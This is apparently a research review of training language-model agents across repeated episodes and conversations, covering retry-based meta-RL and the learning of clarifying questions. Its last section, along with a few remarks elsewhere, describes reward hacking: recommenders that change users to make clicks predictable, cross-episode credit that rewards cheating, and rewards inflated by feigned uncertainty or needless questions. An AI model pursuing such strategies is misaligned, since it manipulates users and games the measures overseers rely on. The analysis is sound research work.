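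That reading is only partly right. At β = 1, again ignoring the discount within attempts, the return of a trial is 10 if the agent solves the task within three attempts and 0 otherwise. This is also the measure used to compare the agents, so a perfectly trained agent would do best at β = 1 on every task. If lower values do better in practice, they must make learning easier, for example because a success on the third attempt is weak evidence of which actions in the first attempt helped. The first-attempt success rate at each β would better show how much early reward the agents give up, since it ought to fall as β rises.

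The memory ablation gave a clearer result.

| Contents of memory | Sokoban | MineSweeper | Webshop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier attempts only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
| Both (the default) | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone did best on all three tasks, perhaps because they are shorter and more focused. On Sokoban, an agent with only the raw record did worse than GiGPO without memory. All three versions keep some form of memory, so it is hard to say how many of LaMer's later successes come from remembering rather than from being more varied.

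The researchers measured how varied each agent's behaviour was by sampling many attempts at the same task, grouping identical ones, and calculating the entropy of the resulting distribution. The untrained model was the most varied, the agent trained on single episodes the least, and LaMer fell in between. Variety helps an agent that gets several tries whether or not it learns anything from them, so this result is stronger evidence of better coverage than of deliberate exploration.

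A reflection can also be useful without being sound. In one published MineSweeper example, the trained agent decides to open cells that are not next to any cell it has already opened. It recommends cell (6, 2) for that reason, then says in the next sentence that this cell is next to an opened cell marked 2. Training rewards a reflection if the next attempt succeeds, without checking whether the reflection is true or consistent.

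### Harder boards, unseen chores and a second opinion

LaMer still led on boards with more boxes or mines than it had trained on. At the hardest setting, it led by 10 points on Sokoban and by 5 on MineSweeper, down from 19 on the MineSweeper training boards.

The researchers tested unfamiliar kinds of task in ALFWorld. They trained agents on four categories of household chore and then added two new ones.

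| ALFWorld category | Prompting | Single-episode training | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 91.9 | 95.5 | 97.7 |
| Examine in light | 52.9 | 83.0 | 100.0 |
| Clean and place | 48.4 | 67.9 | 90.2 |
| Heat and place | 44.8 | 86.6 | 89.5 |
| Cool and place (unseen) | 42.8 | 58.1 | 81.0 |
| Pick two and place (unseen) | 21.2 | 36.0 | 50.2 |

LaMer's leads of 23 and 14 points on the unseen chores are large, but its lead on cleaning, which both agents had practised, was 22. The unseen chore of cooling an object and putting it away is also much like the practised one of heating an object and putting it away. The results show that LaMer keeps its advantage when the task changes modestly, but not why, because the table gives one figure per category without separating first attempts from retries.

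Training with LaMer took about twice as long as training the baseline, because LaMer has to run its attempts one after another, while the baseline can run all of its attempts in parallel.

*MAGE* provides a second comparison of LaMer with GiGPO, with results much less favourable to LaMer. LaMer scored lower than GiGPO on Sokoban (68.8% to 71.9%) and Webshop (70.3% to 79.7%), and only slightly higher on ALFWorld (89.8% to 88.3%). The base model was again Qwen3-4B, but this time it could reason at length before acting, which may explain why GiGPO scored so much higher on Sokoban than in LaMer's own tests. The two set-ups also differ in their length limits. *MAGE* proposes a competing method, so its developers had no particular reason to make LaMer perform as well as possible. Still, LaMer lost its lead on two of the three tasks, which is a reason to treat the size of its gains as specific to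 its own set-up.

### Trials that go on after a success

If the episodes stop at the agent's first success, the information it gathers can only help it reach that success. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a method, ORBIT, in which the agent always plays three episodes and its reward is the number it wins, with no discount for later wins.

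This strengthens the incentive to explore. In the earlier example, the agent could either try with probability *p* of success or spend its first episode looking around and then succeed every time. Looking around now earns 2 successes instead of 0.6. If the agent learns nothing from a success, trying in all three episodes earns 3*p* on average, so looking around is better when *p* is below about 67%. If the agent can repeat a success, the threshold is about 46%, not far above LaMer's 40%, so the change matters less.

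ORBIT uses a deliberately simple design, with no reflection step and the whole transcript kept in the context window. Its optimiser, GRPO, gives every action in a trial the same credit, based on how the trial's number of wins compares with the average of four trials on the same task. An action in the third episode therefore gets credit even for a win in the first, which adds noise but no systematic bias.

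Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rock-paper-scissors, Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on two games it had not trained on, a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind. They trained their main control on the same five games but rewarded it for single episodes.

| Success in the third episode | Untrained | Single-episode training | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 22% | 45% | 55% |
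| Mastermind | 27% | 21% | 59% |

These are success rates for the third episode alone, so unlike pass@k they can fall from one episode to the next. They are therefore better evidence of learning within the trial than most of LaMer's figures. The contrast on Mastermind is striking because single-episode training made the model worse at using its earlier games. On the maze, most of the improvement came from single-episode training.

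To measure exploration, Lin and colleagues counted how many new positions an agent visited in the second episode after failing in the first. The untrained model visited 1.64 on average, the single-episode agent 4.11 and ORBIT 4.69. The single-episode agent therefore achieved about four-fifths of ORBIT's increase over the untrained model without any credit across episodes. The agents failed in different mazes, so the averages don't cover quite the same cases. Visiting new places after a failure also doesn't require an agent to give up reward in the second episode, because repeating a route that has just failed is a poor way to win it.

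The only hint that models give up early reward for later reward comes from the larger ones. As Lin and colleagues increased model size from 4 to 8 to 14 billion weights, third-episode success rose most and first-episode success least, and the first-episode rate could even drop for the largest model. They suggest that larger models may use early episodes to gather information. But for this comparison they used each model's checkpoint with the highest third-episode success. This favours checkpoints that happen to do well on the third episode, regardless of how they do on the first, and could by itself produce some of the pattern.

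Mastermind could provide a much clearer test. A player's best guess is sometimes one that earlier feedback has ruled out, because it splits the remaining possibilities more evenly than any guess that might be correct. Such a guess can't win immediately, which makes it like the informative arm of the eleven-armed bandit. If the code stays the same throughout the trial and each episode allows three guesses, an agent trained on all three episodes should make more of these guesses in its first episode than one trained on single episodes.

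### What happens without credit for later attempts

Rentschler and Roberts found that in small tasks, exploration sometimes appears without credit across episodes. Two later experiments with language models removed that credit but kept the rest of the trial, and in both, removing it changed the final result.

The first is by Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, whose method is called MR-Search. An agent answers a factual question by searching Wikipedia, reflects on its answer, and then searches and answers again. When the agent is in use, nobody tells it whether an answer was right, so it can't stop at a success. Each answer earns a reward in training if it is correct, and the credit for answer *n* in trial *i* is

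$$A_{i,n}=\sum_{n'\ge n}\beta^{\,n'-n}\Big(r_{i,n'}-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_{j,n'}\Big)$$

where *G* is the number of trials on the same question and β is 1. The bracket compares a first answer only with other first answers, and a third answer only with other third answers. If training compared all answers with one common average, first answers would tend to look bad simply because they come before the agent has learned anything.

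Xiao and colleagues score only the agent's last answer, so extra attempts don't raise the score automatically. With a seven-billion-weight model, MR-Search averaged 46.0% across seven question-answering benchmarks, while Search-R1, a comparable agent trained on single answers, averaged 42.1%. With a three-billion-weight model, the scores were 41.4% and 34.7%. Search-R1 improved only marginally when it was allowed to reflect and try again, while MR-Search kept improving beyond the three turns it was trained on.

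Setting β to zero, which removes credit for later answers, lowered MR-Search's average from 46.0% to 43.8%. Search-R1 averaged 43.5% in the same table, higher than in the main comparison. By that figure, nearly all of MR-Search's advantage depended on credit for later answers. Without it, the extra attempts, reflections and reward for every answer added only 0.3 points. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this credit helps because an attempt with a wrong answer may still contain useful searches. Training with β at 1 credits those searches when a later answer draws on them, instead of treating them as part of a failure.

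This result is good evidence that assigning credit across attempts helps, though the individual scores come without error margins. It isn't evidence that the agent gives up early reward for later reward, because a search that helps the second answer would usually have helped the first as well, and the task doesn't force the agent to choose between a good first answer and a well-informed second one.

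Another variant comes closer to forcing that choice. As in E-RL², Xiao and colleagues gave no reward for the first two attempts and trained only on the last two. Accuracy fell on all seven benchmarks, such as from 50.2% to 48.3% on Natural Questions and from 43.6% to 39.4% on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It rose only on ASearcher, a set of harder questions that need long chains of searches, from 41.3% to 43.2%. Free exploration may be useful when the agent can rarely find what it needs in one attempt, but on easier questions it mostly wastes training signal.

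The second experiment is an ablation in *MAGE* that kept the series of three episodes but rewarded each episode only for its own result. The agents still improved from one episode to the next, but their final success was lower than with the full method, which rewards the change in result from one episode to the next. *MAGE* also tested a version that, like LaMer, adds up the results of all episodes. On ALFWorld's household tasks, this version did nearly as well as the full method, at 89.8% against 91.4%. On Webshop's online shopping tasks, it improved by only about 0.8 points over the series, while the full method reached 100%. Nobody has explained why rewarding the change matters so much more on Webshop than on ALFWorld.

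### Learning how an opponent plays

*MAGE* trains agents on series of three games of noughts and crosses or of Kuhn poker, a form of poker played with a three-card deck. The agent isn't told which opponent it faces and has to work out that opponent's strategy from earlier games. In noughts and crosses, the opponents include a search algorithm, players with a preferred pattern and players that move at random. In poker, they range from conservative to aggressive.

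Each game is scored during training by comparing it with others in a group. If a group mixes games against weak and strong opponents, the agent gets credit for having met a weak one. *MAGE* therefore compares only games against the same kind of opponent. With mixed groups, success at noughts and crosses fell from 67.2% to 54.7%.

That 67.2% was against the search algorithm. LaMer reached 60.2% against the same opponent, and GiGPO reached 41.4%. Here, unlike on Sokoban and Webshop, both multi-episode methods clearly beat single-episode training, which makes sense if knowing the opponent helps more than playing well in general. We can't learn much from the poker results, because the untrained model already scored 64.8% and the theoretical maximum was 65.6%.

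The share of draws against a stronger search algorithm, which is almost impossible to beat, rose from 81.2% to 100% by the last game. *MAGE* presents this as learning to defend perfectly. But if these figures are pass@k, the paper's standard measure, an agent that learned nothing and had an independent 81.2% chance of drawing each game would reach 99% after three games.

Games like these would suit a test of whether agents give up early reward for later reward. An agent could make a weak move in the first game to see whether the opponent punishes it, then exploit what it learns in later games. Researchers couldn't detect this from success rates at the end of a series, but they could compare trained agents' first-game moves with those of an agent that expects no second game.

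*From Player to Master* (2026) uses two models. One plays and never changes, while the other, MemoPilot, writes advice after each game and trains on the results of the games that follow. The return leaves out the first game. Unlike in the free episodes described earlier, MemoPilot can't affect the result of this game, because the player has no advice yet. Every later game counts, so MemoPilot could learn to recommend a losing experiment in the second game if better results in the later games made up for the loss.

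### Moving the lesson into the first attempt

Several methods from 2026 also train on a failed attempt, a reflection and a retry, but with nearly the opposite aim. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model tries a task, gets feedback, reflects and tries again. Training then reinforces a successful second attempt and teaches the model to behave the same way without the reflection. The paper reports gains of up to 81% over standard reinforcement learning in multi-step environments and up to 11% in reasoning with tools.

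This works if the lesson, such as not pushing a box into a corner, also holds for other tasks. It can't work if the second attempt succeeded because of a fact that changes from task to task. In the eleven-armed bandit, it would teach the agent to skip the informative pull and guess, just as the agent would learn to do by imitating experts who already know the target.

Training a model on its own corrections also leaves less for retries to improve, since the model then fails less often and in fewer ways that a retry could correct. *R³L* (2026) tracks how often a retry earns more than the first attempt and finds that the ability to improve on a retry can decay during training. To counter this, it also trains the model directly on verified corrections, and it reports that models trained with comparable methods that lack this step lost some of their skill at reflecting and retrying. *Agent Reinforcement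 Learning via Pivotal-Aware Self-Feedback Retry* (2026) likewise adds a comment on the first attempt to the prompt for the next.

Designers can also optimise performance over a series of attempts without changing the model's weights. *Meta-TTL* (2026) searches for written instructions on how to learn from earlier attempts, and judges them over whole sessions of several episodes. The search took 205 to 350 sessions per benchmark and about $30 to $70 in model usage fees. The resulting instructions include assigning credit to earlier decisions, keeping only verified knowledge and limiting exploration. *Actions Should EARN Their Credit* (2026) also keeps the weights fixed, and aims for the highest average score over the last few episodes of a session. Earlier episodes don't count towards that score, so the right memory rules could in principle lead a frozen model to sacrifice reward in them,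 and there would be no training of the model itself to show where the behaviour came from.

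## Training language models to gather information over a conversation

A language model that asks its user a question instead of answering uses a turn without solving the task, but the reply may lead to a better answer later. This is the same trade-off as the maze detour, except that it occurs across turns of a conversation rather than across attempts. Researchers often study it using the game of twenty questions.

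### Sixteen candidates

Suppose that a player has to identify one of 16 equally likely words by asking yes/no questions. Entropy measures the player's uncertainty in bits, and for *n* equally likely candidates it is log₂ *n*, which here is 4 bits. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026), a test of how well models question, rates each question by its expected information gain, the amount by which the answer should reduce entropy on average:

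$$\text{EIG}(q)=H(Y\mid h)-\mathbb{E}_A\big[H(Y\mid h,q,A)\big]$$

Here *Y* is the hidden word, *h* is the conversation so far and *A* is the answer the player has not yet heard. Unlike the value of information in the bandit examples, this quantity measures information in bits, whether or not that information helps the player earn reward.

A question that fits exactly eight of the words leaves eight candidates, or 3 bits, whatever the answer, so it gains 1 bit. A direct guess is right once in 16 times and leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise it leaves 15 candidates, or 3.91 bits. Its expected gain is

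$$4-\tfrac{15}{16}\times 3.91\approx 0.34\text{ bits}$$

The guess's one advantage over the even split is that it can win on this turn. The better choice depends on how many turns remain, as this calculation shows for a player who must name the word to win.

| Turns available | Guess on every turn | Split evenly, then guess on the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 19% | 25% |
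| 4 | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 31% | 100% |

With three or more turns left, the player does better by giving up the small chance of an immediate win. Expected information gain does not depend on how many turns remain. On the last turn, a question that splits the remaining possibilities evenly still gains a full bit, but a player who asks it is certain to lose.

The measure can also mislead when comparing turns. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* divides a question's expected information gain by the remaining uncertainty, because later turns have less uncertainty to remove. But a perfect yes/no question then scores 25% with 16 candidates left and 100% with two, so a rising score may only mean that fewer candidates remain. Comparing each question's expected gain with that of the best possible split avoids this problem.

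### Why a model trained on single replies answers at once

Developers commonly train assistants on people's comparisons of two possible replies. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suggest in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why models often pick one reading of an ambiguous request and answer it. An annotator who sees only the next reply can't tell what a clarifying question would have led to, and may prefer a complete answer that assumes too much.

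Let *p* be the probability that an immediate answer is what the user wanted, *s* the probability that the answer is right after one question, and *c* the cost of the extra turn. If only the next reply counts, answering earns *p* and asking earns nothing. If the score comes from the end of the conversation, asking earns *s* − *c*, so it is the better choice when

$$s-p>c$$

If a request has two equally likely readings and a question would settle which one applies, *p* is 0.5 and *s* is 1, so asking is worthwhile as long as the penalty *c* for the extra turn is less than half the reward for a right answer. When the request is already clear, *s* equals *p*, so asking only loses *c*. Rewarding a model at the end of the conversation therefore teaches it to ask questions, but it learns when not to ask only if each question reduces its reward.

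Training a model to gather information over a conversation doesn't require credit across episodes. The whole conversation is one episode, the user's answers stay in the context, nothing resets, and the ordinary return already counts rewards through the end of the conversation. LaMer, by contrast, credits actions in a failed attempt with success after a reset. An agent can learn to ask excellent questions without any cross-episode incentive, so good questioning is not evidence that it has learned to sacrifice reward in one episode for reward in the next. This distinction depends on where the designers draw the episode boundary. Training on single replies in effect makes each reply an episode, which gives the model as little reason to ask a question as a single-episode maze agent has to look into the side passage.

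### Learning from conversations that went well

The simplest way to train a model on the outcomes of conversations is to have it hold many conversations and train it on the successful ones. Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training a Generally Curious Agent*, did this across ten groups of text-based tasks with a method called PAPRIKA. The groups were twenty questions, guessing a city, Wordle, Mastermind, Battleship, Minesweeper, murder mysteries, customer service, inferring the rule of a cellular automaton (a row of cells that changes by a fixed rule) and finding the best arm of a bandit. Each task allowed between 6 and 21 turns. Programs gave feedback in the rule-based games, and another language model, usually GPT-4o-mini, gave it in the other tasks.

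The agent, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, usually made 20 varied attempts at each training task. Tajwar and colleagues paired the best attempt *w*, the one that succeeded in the fewest turns, with a randomly chosen worse one *l*. The model first learned to imitate the successful attempts. Training then also increased

$$\log\sigma\big(\kappa\,[D(w)-D(l)]\big),\qquad D(x)=\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid h_t)}$$

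where *D* measures how much more probable the agent's words in an attempt have become since this stage began, κ sets the scale and σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. This is a multi-turn form of direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two outputs more probable relative to the worse one. Because the best attempt is the shortest success, wasted questions count against an attempt even though no single question has a price.

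Training on about 22,500 attempts in total raised the average success rate across the ten groups by a relative 47%. The trained model also needed fewer turns, so it wasn't succeeding merely by asking more questions. This suggests that it chose better questions, although better guesses at the end of a game would also shorten it.

To test transfer, Tajwar and colleagues left out one group of tasks at a time, trained on the other nine groups, and tested on the one left out. Success rose from 42.25% to 62.25% on the bandit but barely changed on Mastermind. The bandit result has limited relevance to early sacrifice, because the agent gets 20 pulls and is then judged only on which arm it names as best. The pulls are therefore like episodes whose reward doesn't count. The test set for this group also contains only one bandit configuration.

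Tajwar and colleagues point out that the method can only reinforce behaviour that the starting model already shows occasionally. Because some tasks are too hard for the model to produce a useful success within 20 attempts, the researchers also tried choosing training tasks by how much the results varied relative to their average. In the game twenty questions, this raised success by 1.4 percentage points over choosing tasks at random.

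### Scoring a question by what follows it

PAPRIKA compares whole conversations, whereas Zhang and colleagues score a single reply by simulating what happens next. They took questions that several annotators had answered differently and simulated one user for each answer. When the model asks a clarifying question, each user replies according to the answer they have in mind, and the model then answers each of them. The clarifying question's score is the share of users who get the answer they expected. They score direct answers the same way and prefer them in a tie.

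Suppose four users send the same request, but each expects a different answer. A direct answer can satisfy only one of them, so it scores at most one-quarter. If the model first asks a question that distinguishes their meanings and then answers three of the four users correctly, it scores three-quarters, so training reinforces asking.

Zhang and colleagues used DPO to train three models, each with seven or eight billion weights, on these comparisons. They tested the models on 1,960 search queries from AmbigQA, of which 1,172 were ambiguous. The table gives results for Llama 3. F1 measures the overlap between the system's answers and the annotated ones, as a percentage.

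| System | Questions asked, average | F1, clear requests | F1, ambiguous requests | F1, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0 | 31.2 | 19.2 | 24.8 |
| Always asks, imitation only | 1 | 37.6 | 26.5 | 31.5 |
| Always asks, single-reply reward | 1 | 36.2 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| Always asks, simulated outcomes | 1 | 42.9 | 31.7 | 36.5 |
| Asks or answers, imitation only | 0.40 | 35.3 | 23.5 | 28.2 |
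| Asks or answers, simulated outcomes | 0.57 | 35.2 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

Three of the systems always ask exactly one question, and the same model then writes the final answer. They differ only in how they word the question, so comparing them separates the effect of asking better questions from the effect of asking more. Training on simulated outcomes raised F1 by 5 points over imitation, while a reward model trained on single replies did not help. The results are less clear for the systems that can choose whether to ask. Training on outcomes made them ask more often, and F1 rose by only 0.9 points.

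**STaR-GATE.** Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, applied a similar idea to everyday requests, such as asking for a book recommendation, where the best response depends on who is asking. GPT-4 wrote 110 imaginary personas and, for 25,500 combinations of persona and task, a "gold" response tailored to that person. The model in training, Mistral 7B, could not see the persona. It questioned a second model that played the person, for up to three turns. Each conversation *s* was then scored by

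$$\log p_{\text{base}}(g\mid t,s)$$

which is how probable the starting model finds the gold response *g* after reading the task *t* and the conversation. Out of ten conversations for each combination, training kept the best one for the model to imitate, and then the cycle began again.

After two rounds, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's on 72% of tasks. It is unclear how much of this came from better questions. Both models' conversations had the same range of lengths, so the trained model didn't win by asking more. When the starting model wrote its responses from the trained model's conversations, its win rate over its usual responses was at most 57%, falling back to 50% after a third round. Andukuri and colleagues explain that the starting model had never learned to use such conversations. If so, much of the 72% reflects skill in using the user's answers.

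Two variants failed. When the model was trained only on the questions, it lost the ability to respond and kept asking, which is unsurprising, since the objective doesn't penalize questions. When it was instead trained to imitate the gold responses, it began to make up details about the user. GPT-4 had seen the user's persona when it wrote those responses, so they contained facts that never came up in the conversation. Imitating informed experts causes the same kind of problem in the eleven-armed bandit.

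**CollabLLM.** The method in Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, covers longer conversations and puts a price on the user's time. It scores a reply *m* by the average result of the conversations that could follow it:

$$\text{MR}(m)=\mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R_{\text{task}}-\min(\lambda\cdot\text{tokens},1)+R_{\text{judge}}\big]$$

The first term measures success at the task, and the second penalises the amount of text that the user has to read and write. The third is another model's rating of qualities such as engagement. GPT-4o-mini simulates the user for only a few turns ahead, to save computation. In one example, a user asks for code without saying which of several options they want. A reward for immediate task success gives zero to both a wrong program and a clarifying question. When the reward also takes the next two or three turns into account, the question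 scores much higher.

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B in several ways. The last column below is for online DPO, in which the model being trained generates its own conversations.

| Task | Measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing documents | Similarity to target text (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code | Tests passed, % | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
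| Solving maths problems | Accuracy, % | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

The paper's headline gain of 18.5% is relative to the prompted model, and the absolute gains are between 2 and 4 points. Conversations on the maths problems also shortened from 2,900 to 2,370 tokens, so this model was not just producing more text. Its interactivity rating on documents rose from 62 to 92, but that is weaker evidence of strategic questioning, because the training reward includes a model's rating of engagement, and a model could raise that rating by asking questions whose answers it doesn't need.

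### Credit for each question

As in the maze, useful and useless actions receive the same credit from the final result, so a needlessly repeated question gets as much as the original. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes crediting the conversation as a whole as simple and robust, but notes that the credit is slow to reach important early steps. It also describes MT-GRPO, which gives early turns their own reward plus a portion of the final one.

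The best test of how much this matters comes from Nath, Anindho and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *ECHO*. Their agent has to identify a secret number by questioning GPT-4o-mini about properties such as whether it is even or which range it lies in. The main reward for a question is the fraction of remaining candidates that the answer eliminates:

$$r_t=\frac{|C_t|-|C_{t+1}|}{|C_t|}$$

Splitting 16 candidates evenly earns 0.5. A direct guess would earn about 0.12 on average if the same rule applied to it. Nath and colleagues trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in the same environment with the same rewards. For one copy, they credited every turn with the game's total reward. For the other, they used their method ECHO, which compares each turn's reward only with rewards at the same turn in parallel games.

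| Agent | Games solved | Turns with a new question that eliminated nothing | Elimination compared with an ideal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.0% | 38.6% | 0.352 |
| Whole-game credit | 14.7% | 39.2% | 0.445 |
| Turn-level credit (ECHO) | 45.3% | 18.6% | 0.670 |
| Reference player that knows the number | 86.2% | 29.6% | 0.700 |

These figures are the most direct evidence that the questions became more informative, because the game has a known list of candidates and every elimination can be counted. The small agent solved slightly more games than Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had no training on the game and solved 43.1%. The rate of wasted questions needs some caution, because the reference player always picks the question that eliminates the most candidates and still wasted more turns than ECHO's agent did.

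Most conversations have no list of candidates to count. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, use the model's own belief instead. After each answer in twenty questions, they calculate the probability *b* that the model assigns to the correct word, and reward the turn with

$$r_t=r_{\text{outcome}}+\lambda\max\!\Big(\log\frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}},\,0\Big)+r_{\text{penalty}}$$

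where the penalty covers repetition, bad formatting and the number of turns. The logarithm is closely related to expected information gain. With 16 candidates and correct beliefs, an even split always doubles the probability of the right word, which is a gain of 1 bit. A direct guess gains 4 bits if it is right and 0.09 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.34, the same as before.

Setting the minimum at zero removes the penalty for a fall in belief. This made training more stable, but in principle it also lets an agent earn extra reward by losing confidence and regaining it. Without the minimum, that wouldn't work, because the gains from all turns add up to the total change in belief. Training collapsed when λ was 0.5 or more, and 0.1 worked best.

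Auzina and colleagues compared this with StarPO, which credits the whole game, on 433 unseen words. The success rate of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights was 24.8%, against 16.5% with StarPO. With four billion weights, it was 33.7% against 24.4%. During training, the agents also reduced the number of questions and the share of repeated ones faster than with StarPO. Both methods penalised long games, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the difference. The larger model's belief in the right word grew faster over a game than it did with StarPO, but the smaller model's didn't, so only the larger model's results are direct evidence of more informative questions. Both model sizes also beat StarPO on tasks absent from training, including murder mysteries, where they led by 24.5 and 28.5 points.

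Several related methods differ in which model's probabilities they use. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), an earlier method called IGPO rewards a turn for raising the probability that the model in training assigns to the correct answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) describes IGPO's reward slightly differently, as a rise in the log-probability of success, and notes that a reliable estimate may not be available for every task. *CIGPO* (2026), which trains agents to read evidence rather than to converse, takes its probabilities from a frozen copy of the model so that the reward doesn't drift during training.

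If an agent earns an information reward as soon as its question is answered, it no longer gives up early reward by asking. It can then learn to ask informative questions without learning that they improve the final answer, much as the agents in *Agentic In-Context Learning* learned to pay for tools when each call earned its own reward. Such an agent may also overlook preparatory questions. For example, asking which of two colleagues has read a report reveals nothing about the report, so it earns no immediate information reward, even though it makes the next question far more useful.

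*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) addresses this by adding an estimate of what a question leads to later:

$$R_{\text{turn}}=Q_{\text{lookahead}}+\alpha\min(|\Delta|,\delta_{\max})$$

Here Δ is the set of new pieces of information that the question brought out, and the cap δ stops a single lucky question from dominating training. A question that brings out nothing gets the average lookahead value at that point minus a fixed penalty for the wasted turn. This gives the agent a reason to ask questions that help later ones bring out information, and to stop asking when it is unlikely to learn anything new.

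### Unnecessary questions and simulated users

Zhang and colleagues tested whether their Llama 2 system could tell when to ask a clarifying question. It answered directly 44% of the time. Its choices matched the human labels of "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" in 53.7% of cases, compared with 52.1% for random choices with the same share of direct answers. It was better at recognising when a direct answer was enough, meaning that the request was clear and the system's own answer was correct (61.9%, compared with 55.4% for random choices). The system had therefore learned something about the limits of its own knowledge, but almost nothing about which requests people consider ambiguous.

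CollabLLM was not trained on Abg-CoQA, a set of ambiguous and clear questions, and its results there show both kinds of change. The rates in the second column are 100% minus the reported rates of direct answers.

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Asked when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 16.3% | 9.6% |
| CollabLLM | 52.8% | 27.7% |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% |

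Training more than tripled the rate of useful questions and nearly tripled the rate of needless ones. A measure from signal-detection theory, *d*′, separates a model's ability to distinguish the two cases from its general readiness to ask. Calculated from these rates, *d*′ rises from 0.32 for the untrained model to 0.66 for CollabLLM, so training did improve discrimination. GPT-4o distinguishes the cases about as well, with a *d*′ of 0.69, but asks less often.

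Simulated users can also make clarifying questions look more useful than they are. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, asking clarifying questions raised Llama 3's F1 from 31.2 to 42.9 even on clear requests. They take this to mean that clarification can help a model recover the right answer in general. But GPT-4 played the user and had access to the expected answer. The researchers discarded replies that contained the answer word for word, but other replies could still contain hints that a person who didn't know the answer couldn't give.

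A model might also learn the habits of one simulator. STaR-GATE's win rate peaked at 65% and 62% when other models played the user, down from 72%. Auzina and colleagues' larger agent was less affected, solving between 31% and 38% of games with each of three models giving the answers. Neither test involved people, and Nath and colleagues warn that their agents might question human partners too much.

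Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM on 201 online workers, who each wrote a document with the help of an untrained model, a model prompted to ask questions, or CollabLLM, without being told which. CollabLLM's users reported 17.6% higher satisfaction. They also spent 10.4% less time than users of the untrained model and 15.6% less than users of the prompted one, which often asked unnecessary questions. This is good evidence that the benefit of CollabLLM's questions outweighed the time they took in this setting. However, every participant had to complete at least eight turns, so a needless question early on did not necessarily make the conversation longer. One participant complained that CollabLLM had asked for information they had already given.

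## Cross-episode strategies that designers did not intend

When training credits an action with reward from later episodes, the amount of credit depends on how much reward followed, regardless of how the action helped. The detour in the maze earns credit because it reveals a shortcut. If the reset returned the agent to the start but left opened doors open, an agent that spent ten steps opening a door would earn credit in the same way, although it had learned nothing. Any behaviour that increases reward in later episodes can earn this credit, including behaviour that the designers would call cheating.

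### Changing the users instead of predicting them

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied the problem in systems that were supposed to be short-sighted. In one of their examples, a news site judges its recommender by how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can score higher by predicting better, or by changing who visits the site and what they like until clicks are easier to predict. The second method relies on auto-induced distributional shift, a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own outputs. Such a shift can be harmless or even the purpose of the system, as when a collision warning makes crashes rarer.

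In their terms, an incentive is *present* if some behaviour would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner that, given ample capacity and training, would learn this behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* from one that would not. For example, driving away unpredictable users would raise a recommender's score, but a recommender trained only on the current click gets no credit for doing so, so the incentive is present but hidden. Changing the training procedure can reveal it without changing how the recommender is scored.

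### A test with a delayed benefit

Krueger and colleagues built a very small test for such strategies. At each step, an agent cooperates or defects in a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action. If each step counts as an episode, the previous action is the only thing that carries over from one episode to the next.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
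|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that cooperates always gives up 0.5 points now and gains 1 point on the next step, which is worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should defect. An agent that mostly cooperates fails the test, because it is responding to a delayed effect that the designers meant it to ignore.

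The agent has a single adjustable number, which sets its probability of defecting, and no inputs or memory. When REINFORCE trained it on immediate reward alone, it almost always learned to defect.

The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training (PBT). PBT trains many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each learner's score was its reward on the last step before the comparison. A learner that cooperates with probability *p* earns 0.5*p* − 0.5 per step on average (by calculation), so PBT tends to copy cooperators even while REINFORCE pushes each learner towards defecting. With large populations and frequent comparisons, the agents often cooperated, although the rewards and discount factor had not changed.

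PBT had this effect even when it compared learners after every step, so a longer time horizon cannot fully explain it. Krueger and colleagues suggest that PBT also exploits a correlation, since a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the last step too and is benefiting from it. In their example, one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting and earns 0.5 while the others earn 0, so PBT copies it. If we extend the example, both defectors soon earn −0.5 while the remaining cooperators still earn 0, and PBT replaces the defectors.

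In a control experiment to isolate the effect of the time horizon, the researchers replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE loop that maximised the total reward of the last *T* steps. Agents cooperated only when *T* was greater than 1. This version is the closest to RL² because it sums reward across the boundary that the inner loop ignores.

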